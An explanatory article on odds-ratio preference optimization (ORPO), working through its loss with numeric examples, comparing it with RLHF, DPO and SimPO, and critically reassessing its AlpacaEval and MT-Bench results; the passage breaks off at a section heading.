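# Does single-stage odds-ratio preference training (ORPO) produce coherent and safe answers? The evidence and how to test it

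## What single-stage preference training leaves out, and what is claimed for it

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) turns a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers people. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), at the South Korean research university KAIST, first described it in *ORPO* that March. It trains on pairs of answers, a better and a worse one for each prompt, and does in one training run what the established methods do in two or three. Each step it omits had a purpose, and whether the resulting models are as good is an open question.

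### From a base model to an assistant

A base model is a network trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It encodes a great deal of knowledge but is poor at answering questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later training stages, answers in two sentences and stops.

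From here on, the example is another of Lambert's prompts, in which a user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practice the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer answer acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests doing one practice run now and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then recommends rest. A base model might well give neither answer and instead write the next post in an imaginary forum thread.

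Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Developers collect prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. With the warm answer as its target, the model learns to address the user, give advice and stop. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good demonstrations are expensive and that qualities like tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to imitate. People find it much easier to compare two candidate answers.

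Such a comparison yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the warm answer marked as chosen, and the blunt one marked as rejected. The label records which answer was preferred but not why. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which somebody asks who the South African president is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma". The chosen answer names Cyril Ramaphosa in full sentences and warns that the information may be out of date. A model could learn from this pair to be accurate, or just to be long-winded.

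The classical way to use these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Next they trained a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference z between two answers' scores into the predicted probability that a labeler will prefer the first. If the warm answer scores 2 and the blunt one 1, the predicted probability that a labeler will pick the warm one is 73%. Finally, the language model generated answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored them, and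 PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Answers generated by the current version of the model during training are called on-policy data.

A reward model is reliable only on text resembling its training data, so the pipeline keeps a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, for that last step. It subtracts from the score a penalty that grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from the reference model's. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Without it, a model might learn to open every reply with "That sounds really stressful" because that sentence scores well.

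The main contribution of Rafailov and colleagues was to show that preference training doesn't need a separate reward model. Their method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). At the optimum of the RLHF objective, an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model. Two answers to the same prompt share the extra term, so it cancels when they are compared, and the developer can train the language model directly on the pairs as if it were the reward model. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the warm answer relative to the reference and halved that of the blunt one. With β at 0.1, the gap in implied reward is about 0.14, a preference of only 53%,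 so the loss still favors widening the gap. DPO normally starts from an SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference.

### Three simplifications

ORPO omits the reward model, the reference model and the separate SFT stage used in RLHF with PPO. The literature does not always distinguish these three omissions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, classify DPO as "one-stage" because it fits no reward model, although an SFT stage usually comes before it. SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), proposed two months after ORPO, uses the average log probability of an answer's tokens as its reward, so it needs no separate reward model, and trains the chosen answer to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. It also needs no reference model, but it still starts from an SFT model.

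| Method | Reward model | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Answers used for preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | yes | yes | yes | the model's own, generated during training |
| DPO | no | yes | normally | a fixed dataset |
| SimPO | no | no | yes | a fixed dataset |
| ORPO | no | no | no | a fixed dataset |

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sorts the methods in much the same way and treats "single-stage" as the distinguishing property of ORPO alone.

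If DPO matches PPO on a test, that is evidence about whether training needs a separate reward model. If SimPO beats DPO, that is evidence about whether training needs a reference model, but it doesn't show whether a developer can skip SFT. Meng and colleagues tested ORPO itself, but they started it from the same SFT checkpoint as the other methods, and they report that this gave better results than starting from the base model. Their ORPO scores therefore measure the ORPO loss in a two-stage pipeline, and the improvement they report is some evidence against using a single stage.

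ORPO still includes imitation, since its loss is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answers plus a penalty on the rejected ones. It drops the separate SFT run before preference training, and in practice often the data used in that run. Zephyr, a family of DPO models that Hong and colleagues use for comparison, went through SFT on about 200,000 conversations before preference training.

### The pilot experiment behind ORPO

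The case for ORPO began with a gap in the SFT loss, which includes the probabilities of the tokens in the target answer but has no term for the rejected answer. To see the effect of this gap, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. For each batch, they also recorded the log probability of the rejected answers. The log probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers rose together, and some rejected answers ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

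This is unsurprising in the presentation example, where both answers address the user directly and recommend practice and rest. A model trained to give such words a higher probability in one answer will also give them a higher probability in the other. The mathematics of this spill-over is called *learning dynamics*, and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies it to models that refuse harmless requests. To a first approximation, a training step's effect on another prediction depends on the overlap between the two gradients, meaning how far both predictions depend on the same parameters. The gradients for the two answers here overlap considerably because both answers advise the same nervous speaker.

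Hong and colleagues concluded that SFT needs a penalty for the rejected answer. An older technique, unlikelihood training, similarly lowers the probability of recently used tokens to stop a model from repeating itself. Their method uses the rejected answer in each pair as the example of what to avoid, so nobody has to list unwanted tokens.

The pilot used one small model and one dataset, and part of the effect is what SFT is meant to do, since a model moving from web text to dialogue should assign higher probability to all dialogue, including mediocre dialogue. A more serious limit is that DPO and PPO are already based on the premise that imitation alone does not teach preferences, and they make the rejected kind of answer less likely after SFT. The pilot therefore supports including a penalty at some point in training, but it does not test whether the penalty works equally well while the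 model is still learning to answer at all. The argument for combining SFT and preference training is mostly that it takes less compute.

### How large the saving is

For each preference pair, DPO runs both answers through the model being trained and a frozen reference model to get their probabilities, which takes four forward passes. ORPO has no reference model, so it needs only two forward passes and keeps one model in memory instead of two. Hong and colleagues timed both methods on Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, training once through the UltraFeedback preference dataset on two A100 graphics processors. DPO took 12.6 hours, not counting the SFT run it needs beforehand, and ORPO took 5.5 hours, 56% less. ORPO could also fit four examples at a time on each processor, while DPO could fit only one.

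ORPO halves the forward passes but saves only about a quarter of the computation, because the model in training still needs a backward pass, which computes the updates and takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Counting a forward pass as one unit, a pair takes eight units under DPO and six under ORPO. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and eight H100 processors, and found that SimPO took about 20% less time, close to this estimate, and used about 10% less memory. The memory saving is so small partly because a frozen copy holds only weights, while a model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimizer data. They also note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model's passes separately from the training itself, which is not the usual practice. Most of the 56% must therefore come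 from something other than the missing passes, probably the larger batches that ORPO can fit on two processors with little spare memory.

Dropping the reference model may be the main appeal for people with little hardware. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, which can determine whether a training run is possible. The guide also says that a model trained without the reference has less to keep it from collapsing or drifting.

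Skipping SFT saves a training run only if a group starts from a base model rather than one that has already been through SFT. Pipelines at the large laboratories have grown longer. Lambert describes current practice as SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and says this last stage takes a growing share of the computation. Merging the first two stages would probably save such a laboratory little, and ORPO's savings matter most to small teams adapting an open model.

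### Preferred, coherent, safe

Training that uses less compute is worthwhile only if the answers are as good, and "good" covers three claims, some of which can hold when others fail. For example, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Yet toxic output fell by only about a quarter when the prompt asked for respectful language, and Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias.

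The claim that people *prefer* the answers of ORPO-trained models is about comparisons. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and a model's win rate is the share of prompts on which its answer is picked. The judge may be a person, a reward model or another language model (an LLM judge), and the win rate depends on the judge. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their own training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, which they do not equate with human values at large.

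An answer is *coherent* if it is fluent, stays on topic and is consistent with itself. A reply to the panicking speaker would be incoherent if it repeated one sentence until the space ran out, drifted into the history of slide projectors, or recommended an early night in its first line and rehearsal until dawn in its last. A judge who skims will miss the contradiction. These faults are especially worth testing for after preference training, because a loss that lowers the probability of some text can damage the rest. DPO gives a pair more weight the more wrongly the model ranks its two answers, and Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make a model degenerate. Meng and colleagues got long, repetitive output from SimPO when they stopped averaging over the length of the answer.

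Here, a model is *safe* if it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Suppose another user asks what to slip into a colleague's coffee so that he cannot give his presentation. The share of such prompts that draw harmful content from the model is its attack success rate. A model could bring this to zero by refusing everyone, including the nervous speaker, so a test also needs the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model turns away. Skill at following instructions does not guarantee safety. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) warned that better instruction-following may make models easier to misuse, and called reliable refusal an open research problem. A preference pair about stage fright does not teach a model how to respond to the coffee request. If an ORPO-trained model refuses that request, the refusal has to come from harmful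 prompts among the training pairs or from something the base model had already learned.

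## How the odds-ratio loss changes a model, with numbers

ORPO adds a penalty, scaled by λ, to the SFT loss. The penalty shrinks as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. At the λ that Hong and colleagues used for their Mistral models, the model learns mostly from the chosen answer and rather little from the rejected one.

### From token probabilities to a penalty

In the earlier example of the panicking speaker, the warm answer is the chosen one and the blunt answer is the rejected one. ORPO averages the natural logarithms of each answer's token probabilities. Suppose the average is −0.8 for the warm answer and −1.0 for the blunt one.

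Exponentiating the averages gives c = 0.449 for the warm (chosen) answer and r = 0.368 for the blunt (rejected) one. Each is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, so it is roughly the probability of a typical token. Without the averaging, a long answer would look much less probable than a short one because it has more tokens.

The next step converts c and r into odds, c/(1 − c) and r/(1 − r), which come to 0.816 and 0.582. Their ratio is 1.40, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.338. The penalty applies the same σ function that turns reward differences into predicted preferences:

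penalty = −log σ( log[c/(1 − c)] − log[r/(1 − r)] )

In the example the penalty is 0.538. It would be 0.693 if the two answers had equal odds, and it approaches zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead. The full loss for the pair is

loss = −log c + λ × penalty

where −log c is the SFT term, averaged over tokens like the rest. The SFT term is 0.8 here, so the loss is 0.854 with λ at 0.1 and 1.338 with λ at 1.

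Hong and colleagues explain odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to produce the answer than not to produce it. That would be right for the probability of a whole answer, but c and r are averages, and Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that a length-normalized value is no longer strictly a probability. If the warm answer has 100 tokens, the model's actual probability of writing it word for word is e^(−80), or about 2 in 10^35, which is far smaller than the average. When the probability is that small, 1 minus it is practically 1 and the odds practically equal the probability, so the odds in ORPO differ from plain probabilities only because of the averaging.

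### How the gradient divides the work

The gradient of the loss determines how strongly a training step acts on each answer. It is easiest to measure this per unit of average log probability, so that the SFT term alone pulls the chosen answer up with a strength of exactly 1. The penalty adds a further pull on the chosen answer and a push down on the rejected one:

extra pull on the chosen answer = λ × d/(1 − c)

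push on the rejected answer = λ × d/(1 − r)

The factor d is 1/(1 + odds ratio), which is 0.416 in the example. It is 0.5 when the two answers have equal odds, approaches 1 when the rejected answer has much higher odds, and approaches 0 when the preferred answer does. If the blunt answer's average log-probability fell from −1.0 to −2.0, d would drop to 0.161, and the pair would contribute much less to further preference learning.

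The two weights, 1/(1 − c) and 1/(1 − r), increase with an answer's likelihood. Each is 1.1 when the typical token has a probability of 0.1, 2 at 0.5, and 10 at 0.9, so an improbable answer gets almost no amplification. Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when an answer's likelihood is low, which contradicts their own equation. Their next sentence, that learning on the chosen answer speeds up as its likelihood increases, fits the direction of the weight.

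That sentence leaves out d, which shrinks as the chosen answer improves. Multiplying the two factors gives a pull of o/(c + o(1 − c)), where o is the rejected answer's odds. With the blunt answer fixed at odds of 0.582 and λ = 1, the pull starts near 1 when the warm answer is very improbable, is 0.756 in the example, and falls toward 0.582 as the warm answer approaches certainty. The penalty's pull therefore weakens modestly as c rises, and would grow only if the rejected answer's typical token had a probability above one half.

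The derivation also has two sign errors. An intermediate line in the appendix omits a minus sign, and the final formula lacks its leading minus sign, so it gives the direction of the update rather than the gradient of the loss. Neither error affects how the method works, and Gorbatovski and colleagues give the gradient with the correct sign.

### What λ decides

With λ at 0.1, the push down on the blunt answer is 0.1 × 0.416/0.632, or 0.066. The pull up on the warm answer is 1.076, about sixteen times as strong, and the SFT term supplies 1 of that. If the model instead ranked the blunt answer higher, at −0.8 against −1.0 for the warm one, the push would still be only 0.106. At this λ, the push can't match the pull as long as the rejected answer's typical token has a probability below 0.9.

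This matters because raising the probability of one answer tends to raise the other's too, as in the pilot experiment. Suppose the gradients of the two answers are equally large and a certain fraction of any change in one carries over to the other. The blunt answer then becomes *more* probable whenever that fraction exceeds the push divided by the pull. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ and recorded the log probabilities, so we can compare the arithmetic for the example pair with a real model's results.

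| λ | Pull up on the chosen answer | Push down on the rejected answer | Spill-over above which the rejected answer rises | Result in Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.076 | 0.066 | 6% | chosen rose, rejected did not fall |
| 0.5 | 1.378 | 0.329 | 24% | chosen rose, rejected fell |
| 1.0 | 1.756 | 0.659 | 38% | both fell, rejected further |

With λ at 0.1, the model learned to produce preferred answers but learned little about avoiding rejected ones. The average log probabilities of the two stayed close together throughout training. Hong and colleagues also chose 0.1 for both of the Mistral models they released. They used 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft. Their abstract describes the penalty as minor, which is accurate for these models.

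Imitation does make the alternatives somewhat less likely. The token probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of the warm answer's first word lowers that of the blunt answer's first word. This competition stops once the answers diverge, because their later words follow different text. If the chosen answer to the coffee request were a refusal and the rejected one a helpful list of sedatives, the model would learn to open with the refusal. But at a λ of 0.1, if something got it past the opening, it might assign the rest of the list about the same probability as before training.

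The table's last row is harder to explain. At λ = 1 the chosen answer gets a direct pull of 1.756. If the two answers' gradients are equally large, pushing down the rejected answer could offset at most 0.659 of that, so the chosen answer's probability should still rise, but in Mistral it fell. Probably the rejected answers had larger gradients than the chosen ones, or the pushes from other pairs in the same batch added up. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this sort of coupling gradient entanglement. It argues that when the chosen answer is ideal, as with a human demonstration in mathematics or coding, its probability should rise or at least not fall, so that the model remains likely to produce it.

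Hong and colleagues compared Mistral models trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. The model with the larger λ did worse on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, which usually have one right answer, and better on science and technology, the humanities and roleplay. They suggest that a large λ makes the model adapt too closely to the chosen answers, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that those answers became less probable. A simpler explanation is that the model moved away from both the chosen and rejected answers, which would hurt performance more where only one answer is right. The comparison involves only one model at each setting, so there is little evidence for either explanation.

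A λ of 1 doesn't always have this effect either. When Hong and colleagues used it to train OPT-350M on the HH-RLHF data, the rejected answers became less probable while the chosen ones gained about as much probability as under SFT alone, which is how the method should work. The right λ evidently depends on the model and the data, as Hong and colleagues also say.

It is easy to confuse λ with β, a temperature that Gorbatovski and colleagues added to ORPO. They warn that some code libraries use the name "beta" for what is really λ. λ multiplies the finished penalty, whereas β multiplies the log odds ratio *inside* σ:

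penalty with temperature = −log σ( β × log odds ratio )

The original ORPO fixes β at 1. Changing β alters how soon the penalty fades as the model learns to rank a pair correctly. For a pair that the model already ranks well, with a log odds ratio of 3, the fading factor is 0.047 at β = 1 and 0.43 at β = 0.1. Raising β therefore shifts training from pairs the model has already learned toward pairs it still gets wrong. Changing λ can't do this, because it scales every pair's penalty by the same factor. Tuning β improved the answers in tests by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

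### Odds or plain probabilities

A simpler penalty would use the ratio of the probabilities, c/r, instead of the odds ratio. Hong and colleagues argue that this would be too harsh for a model that is still learning to answer. To support this, they first ran a simulation. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, treated each pair as the probabilities of two answers, and plotted the log probability ratio and the log odds ratio. They multiplied the log probability ratio by a β of 0.2 or 1, as methods based on that ratio do.

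Log odds ratios vary much more widely than log probability ratios. When the two answers' probabilities are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 2.57 for the log odds ratio, 1.41 for the log probability ratio with β = 1, and 0.28 with β = 0.2. Hong and colleagues reason that because the probability ratio gives σ smaller inputs, training must push the two answers' probabilities further apart to lower the loss. That would suppress the words of the rejected answer too much, and the text could degenerate.

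The example supports the direction of this argument. With the warm answer held at −0.8, the penalty drops to 0.1 when the blunt answer falls to −2.54 under the odds ratio, or to −3.05 under the plain probability ratio. At λ = 1, the odds ratio pushes the blunt answer down harder at the start of training (0.659, against 0.450 for the plain ratio), but its push fades sooner. By the time the blunt answer has reached −4, the push is 0.023 from the odds ratio and 0.039 from the plain ratio.

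A larger β has the same effect, though. With the plain log ratio multiplied by 1.6, the blunt answer has to fall only to −2.21, less far than with odds. The simulation used no β above 1, and a β of about 1.8 would have given the two distributions equal standard deviations. Uniform draws are also an unrealistic model of language, since they include many pairs in which one answer's typical token has a probability of 0.95 and the other's 0.05. Two fluent answers to the same question will usually have much closer probabilities.

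*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), which analyses the losses of DPO and its relatives, shows that the log odds ratio is close to the gap between the two answers' average log probabilities multiplied by 1/(1 − r), when the chosen answer is more probable and the gap is small. In the example, the gap is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1.58, which gives 0.316, while the exact figure is 0.338. ORPO's penalty is thus nearly the same as the SimPO penalty of Meng and colleagues, except that ORPO has no margin and its β varies from pair to pair, increasing with the probability of the rejected answer. Zhao and colleagues remark that the literature had overlooked this connection.

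Hong and colleagues also compared the two ratios directly on UltraFeedback. With the probability ratio, the rejected answers' average log probability quickly dropped below −4. With the odds ratio, it got that low only after the model had begun to overfit. They used identical hyperparameters for both, which leaves the two penalties on different scales, and scale is the point in dispute. They also report only the probabilities, not whether the answers got worse. The experiment supports the odds ratio as a reasonable default for someone who doesn't want to tune β, but it doesn't show that odds have any advantage over a probability ratio with a well-chosen β.

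### The imitation term inside the penalty

Gorbatovski and colleagues rewrote the penalty in a way that raises a question about the SFT term. With some algebra, the penalty becomes

penalty = −log c − log(1 − r) + log[ c(1 − r) + r(1 − c) ]

The example gives 0.8000 + 0.4587 − 0.7203 = 0.5384, as before. The first term, −log c, is the SFT loss on the chosen answer.

The first two terms together form the penalty in aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), another single-stage method, which *ASFT* (2024) introduced six months after ORPO. Its full loss is −(1 + λ) log c − λ log(1 − r). *ASFT* criticizes DPO and similar losses for lowering the probability of rejected answers faster than they raise that of chosen ones. The ASFT loss scores the chosen and rejected answers separately and doesn't use the gap between them.

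Two biased coins help to show what the extra term in ORPO does. Let one land heads with probability c and the other with probability r. ASFT's penalty is the negative logarithm of the chance that the first lands heads and the second tails, which is 0.284 in the example. ORPO's penalty uses the same chance *given that the coins land differently*, which is 0.284/0.487, or 0.584. Dividing by 0.487 is what makes ORPO a method for ranking pairs. If the warm answer approaches certainty, ORPO's push on the blunt one fades to nothing, while ASFT, at λ = 1, goes on pushing with the same strength of 0.582. The division can only lower the penalty, because 0.487 is itself a probability, so ORPO's loss is never larger than ASFT's. (Gorbatovski and colleagues prove this under the condition that c and r add up to at most 1, but the coins show that the condition is unnecessary.)

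Since −log c already appears inside the penalty, Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that adding the SFT loss again may be redundant. They propose a separate SFT stage followed by training on the penalty alone, which gave better results than a single stage in their experiments. The identity alone is a weaker argument for redundancy than it looks, because −log c pulls the warm answer up with a strength of 1, but the last term in the formula cancels 0.244 of that, leaving the 0.756 from before.

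More importantly, the penalty depends only on the ratio of the odds. Suppose training cut the odds of both answers to a tenth of their current values. The average log probabilities would fall to −2.58 and −2.90, and the typical token of the warm answer would have a probability of 7.5% instead of 45%. The odds ratio would still be 1.40 and the penalty still 0.538, even though the model would be far less likely to write either answer. The separate SFT term would rise from 0.8 to 2.58.

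Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this weakness of contrastive losses *likelihood underdetermination*. Such losses constrain the probability of two answers relative to each other but not the probability of either one, so both can lose probability to text that nobody rated. They report that the resulting models tend to drift from the expected patterns and behave as if they were exploiting a faulty reward model, although there isn't one. ORPO's SFT term protects against this, but the chosen answers' probability fell at λ = 1, which suggests that the protection can fail when the penalty is large. Moving the SFT loss to an earlier stage removes that protection from the preference stage. The model then starts from a good place, but preference training has to rely on small steps to keep it there.

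### What the model loses and keeps without a reference

In RLHF with PPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to answers the model has just generated, so it covers whatever the model is currently likely to write. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces its constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training, and give this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than PPO. ORPO has no constraint tying it to a reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how far models had moved from a reference and found that with odds-based losses the distance did not start near zero, even at a high β, although β still indirectly limited the size of the updates.

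A reference model also provides a baseline for each answer. DPO starts with the trained model and the reference identical, so every pair begins with an implied reward gap of zero, regardless of how fluent its answers are. ORPO compares the answers' probabilities directly. If the base model gives the blunt answer a higher probability, perhaps because forum posts are full of blunt advice, ORPO treats the pair as wrongly ranked from the start and gives it more weight. If the warm answer already has the higher probability, the pair gets less weight. At first, ORPO is therefore partly correcting for the base model's familiarity with a style of writing, which may have little to do with why a labeler preferred one answer.

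That leaves the SFT term, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a way of forcing some regularization on a method without a reference model. Raheja and Pochhi also list "SFT + odds" as ORPO's regularization. The SFT term also discourages the model from collapsing onto a single answer. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that maximizing reward with no constraint puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The SFT loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model matches the distribution of chosen answers, so a dataset with several good styles of advice pulls the model toward all of them.

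This anchor keeps the model close to the chosen answers in the dataset rather than to its starting point, as a reference model would. That is better when training begins from a base model, because a model that stayed close to the base model would still produce text like forum threads and gambling laws. DPO avoids this problem because its reference model has normally been through SFT.

However, the SFT term applies only to prompts in the training data. If those contain no arithmetic or questions about poisons, the loss includes nothing to preserve the model's arithmetic or any caution it has learned about poisons. Drift is then limited only by practical choices, such as the size of the training steps and when training stops. Hong and colleagues ran ORPO for up to ten passes through the data and, for most of their models, kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Single-stage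 training also needs fairly large steps, because the model has to learn to answer while it learns preferences. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched learning rates from 6 to 10 millionths when they started from a base model, and from 0.5 to 1 millionth when they started from an SFT model. A single-stage model therefore learns preferences at about ten times the usual rate, without a reference model to limit drift.

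## The first results and how far their measurements can be trusted

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO almost entirely with automatic judges. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo compared or graded the larger models' answers, and a small reward model scored the smaller models' answers. No person compared any answers, so the results are evidence of human preferences only to the extent that the automatic judgments match people's.

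### AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions typical of what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. The tested model and a fixed baseline model each answer every instruction, and an LLM judge receives the two answers in random order. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the judge outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so the baseline scores 50% against itself.

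Hong and colleagues used both versions of AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval 1 compares each model with text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and uses GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 is much harder because GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 48.37 (1.77) | 0.11 (0.06) |
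| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 50.63 (1.77) | 0.78 (0.22) |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO | 71.80 (1.59) | 6.35 (0.74) |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | RLHF, by Meta | 71.34 (1.59) | 4.96 (0.67) |
| Llama-2 Chat 13B | RLHF, by Meta | 81.09 (1.38) | 7.70 (0.83) |
| Llama-2 7B | ORPO | 81.26 (1.37) | 9.44 (0.85) |
| Zephyr-β (Mistral 7B) | SFT, then DPO | 90.60 (1.03) | 10.99 (0.96) |
| Mistral-ORPO-α (7B) | ORPO | 87.92 (1.14) | 11.33 (0.97) |
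| Mistral-ORPO-β (7B) | ORPO, cleaned data | 91.41 (1.15) | 12.20 (0.98) |

The largest gap between ORPO and DPO is on Phi-2, where ORPO beat SFT plus DPO by 21 points on AlpacaEval 1 and 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Both gaps are seven to nine times the standard error of the difference, which is too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

A weak baseline might, though, and DPO seems to have barely worked here. It added only 2.3 points to the SFT model's score on AlpacaEval 1, which is within the margin of error. Its 0.78% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is below those of the bottom five systems on the March 2024 leaderboard, which Dubois and colleagues report as 1.8% to 3.5%.

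The training set-ups were also unequal. The DPO models had one pass of SFT and up to three of preference training, with β fixed at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. That rate is five to ten times what Gorbatovski and colleagues later tried on models after SFT. In most of the DPO runs, the loss on held-out pairs was rising by the third pass, so Hong and colleagues kept an earlier version. ORPO had up to ten passes, but they did not run SFT alone for that long. Some of the 21 points may therefore come from longer imitation of good answers rather than from the odds-ratio penalty.

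The same comparison failed on Llama-2 7B. Hong and colleagues report that one pass of SFT, with or without three passes of DPO after it, produced models whose outputs could not be evaluated. They take this as support for ORPO, which did produce a working model, but a fault in the set-up, such as a model that never learned to stop, would explain the failure at least as well. One pass of SFT on tens of thousands of good answers is normally enough to make a 7B model respond sensibly, and at a small λ the ORPO loss is mostly the SFT loss. Without these baselines, the paper has no 7B comparison of ORPO and DPO in which one group trained both models on the same data.

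The comparison models for the 7B models come from the official leaderboard, and their developers used other data. Llama-2 Chat is the least suitable comparison because Meta trained it on preferences from people. GPT-4's ratings determine which answer in each UltraFeedback pair counts as chosen, so an ORPO model trained on UltraFeedback learns the preferences of the model family that later judges it.

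Zephyr-β is a better comparison, since it also started from Mistral 7B and was trained on UltraFeedback. Mistral-ORPO-α scored 0.34 points higher than Zephyr-β on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.68 points lower on AlpacaEval 1. If the two models' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.5 on AlpacaEval 1, so neither gap is clear evidence of a better model. Mistral-ORPO-β scored higher than Zephyr-β on both tests, but it was trained on a cleaned copy of the data. That cleaning raised the AlpacaEval 1 score by 3.5 points, more than any difference between ORPO and Zephyr-β in the table.

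A tie is a fairer reading of the results than the abstract's claim that ORPO surpasses Zephyr. A tie is still a good result for ORPO, because Zephyr-β had also been through SFT on 200,000 conversations that the ORPO models weren't trained on. It suggests that a 7B model doesn't need that extra stage to score well with this judge. It doesn't show what the same SFT data would have added to ORPO.

### MT-Bench and tests with right answers

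MT-Bench has only 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's. Mistral-ORPO-α averaged 7.23 and Mistral-ORPO-β 7.32, ahead of the 6.86 of Llama-2 Chat 70B, a model ten times their size. Zephyr-β scored 7.33. Its lead of 0.01 over Mistral-ORPO-β amounts to one or two points in total across 160 grades, so grading a single Mistral-ORPO-β answer that much higher would erase it.

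On the follow-up questions alone, Mistral-ORPO-β scored 7.00 and Zephyr-β scored 6.98, although Mistral-ORPO-β was trained on UltraFeedback, which contains only single-turn conversations, while Zephyr-β's SFT data included multi-turn ones. The ORPO model could evidently carry a conversation into a second turn. It was weak at coding and mathematics, which Hong and colleagues attributed to a lack of training data.

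MT-Bench is too coarse to separate models this close. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that created MT-Bench, compares it with newer benchmarks. Among 20 leading models, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of pairs with 95% confidence, against 83.2% for AlpacaEval with length control and 87.4% for Arena-Hard, which LMSYS also created.

MT-Bench still ranked those models much as Chatbot Arena's voters did, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A high correlation across a group of models therefore doesn't guarantee that a benchmark can separate models of similar quality. The correlation also depends on how widely the models vary in quality. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena over 38 models, while LMSYS found 0.91 for the same comparison over its 20 leading models.

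The appendices to the final ORPO paper include some tests that need no judge. On IFEval, whose instructions a program can check, Mistral-ORPO-β followed 66% of the individual instructions under the looser of two scoring rules, but Hong and colleagues give no other model's score for comparison. They compare it with Zephyr-β on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. Zephyr-β did better on ARC (62.0 against 60.7) and MMLU (61.1 against 59.5), while Mistral-ORPO-β did better on HellaSwag (85.0 against 84.4) and Winogrande (79.6 against 77.7). This too looks like a draw, but such tests have little to do with whether people like an answer.

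### Win rates from a reward model

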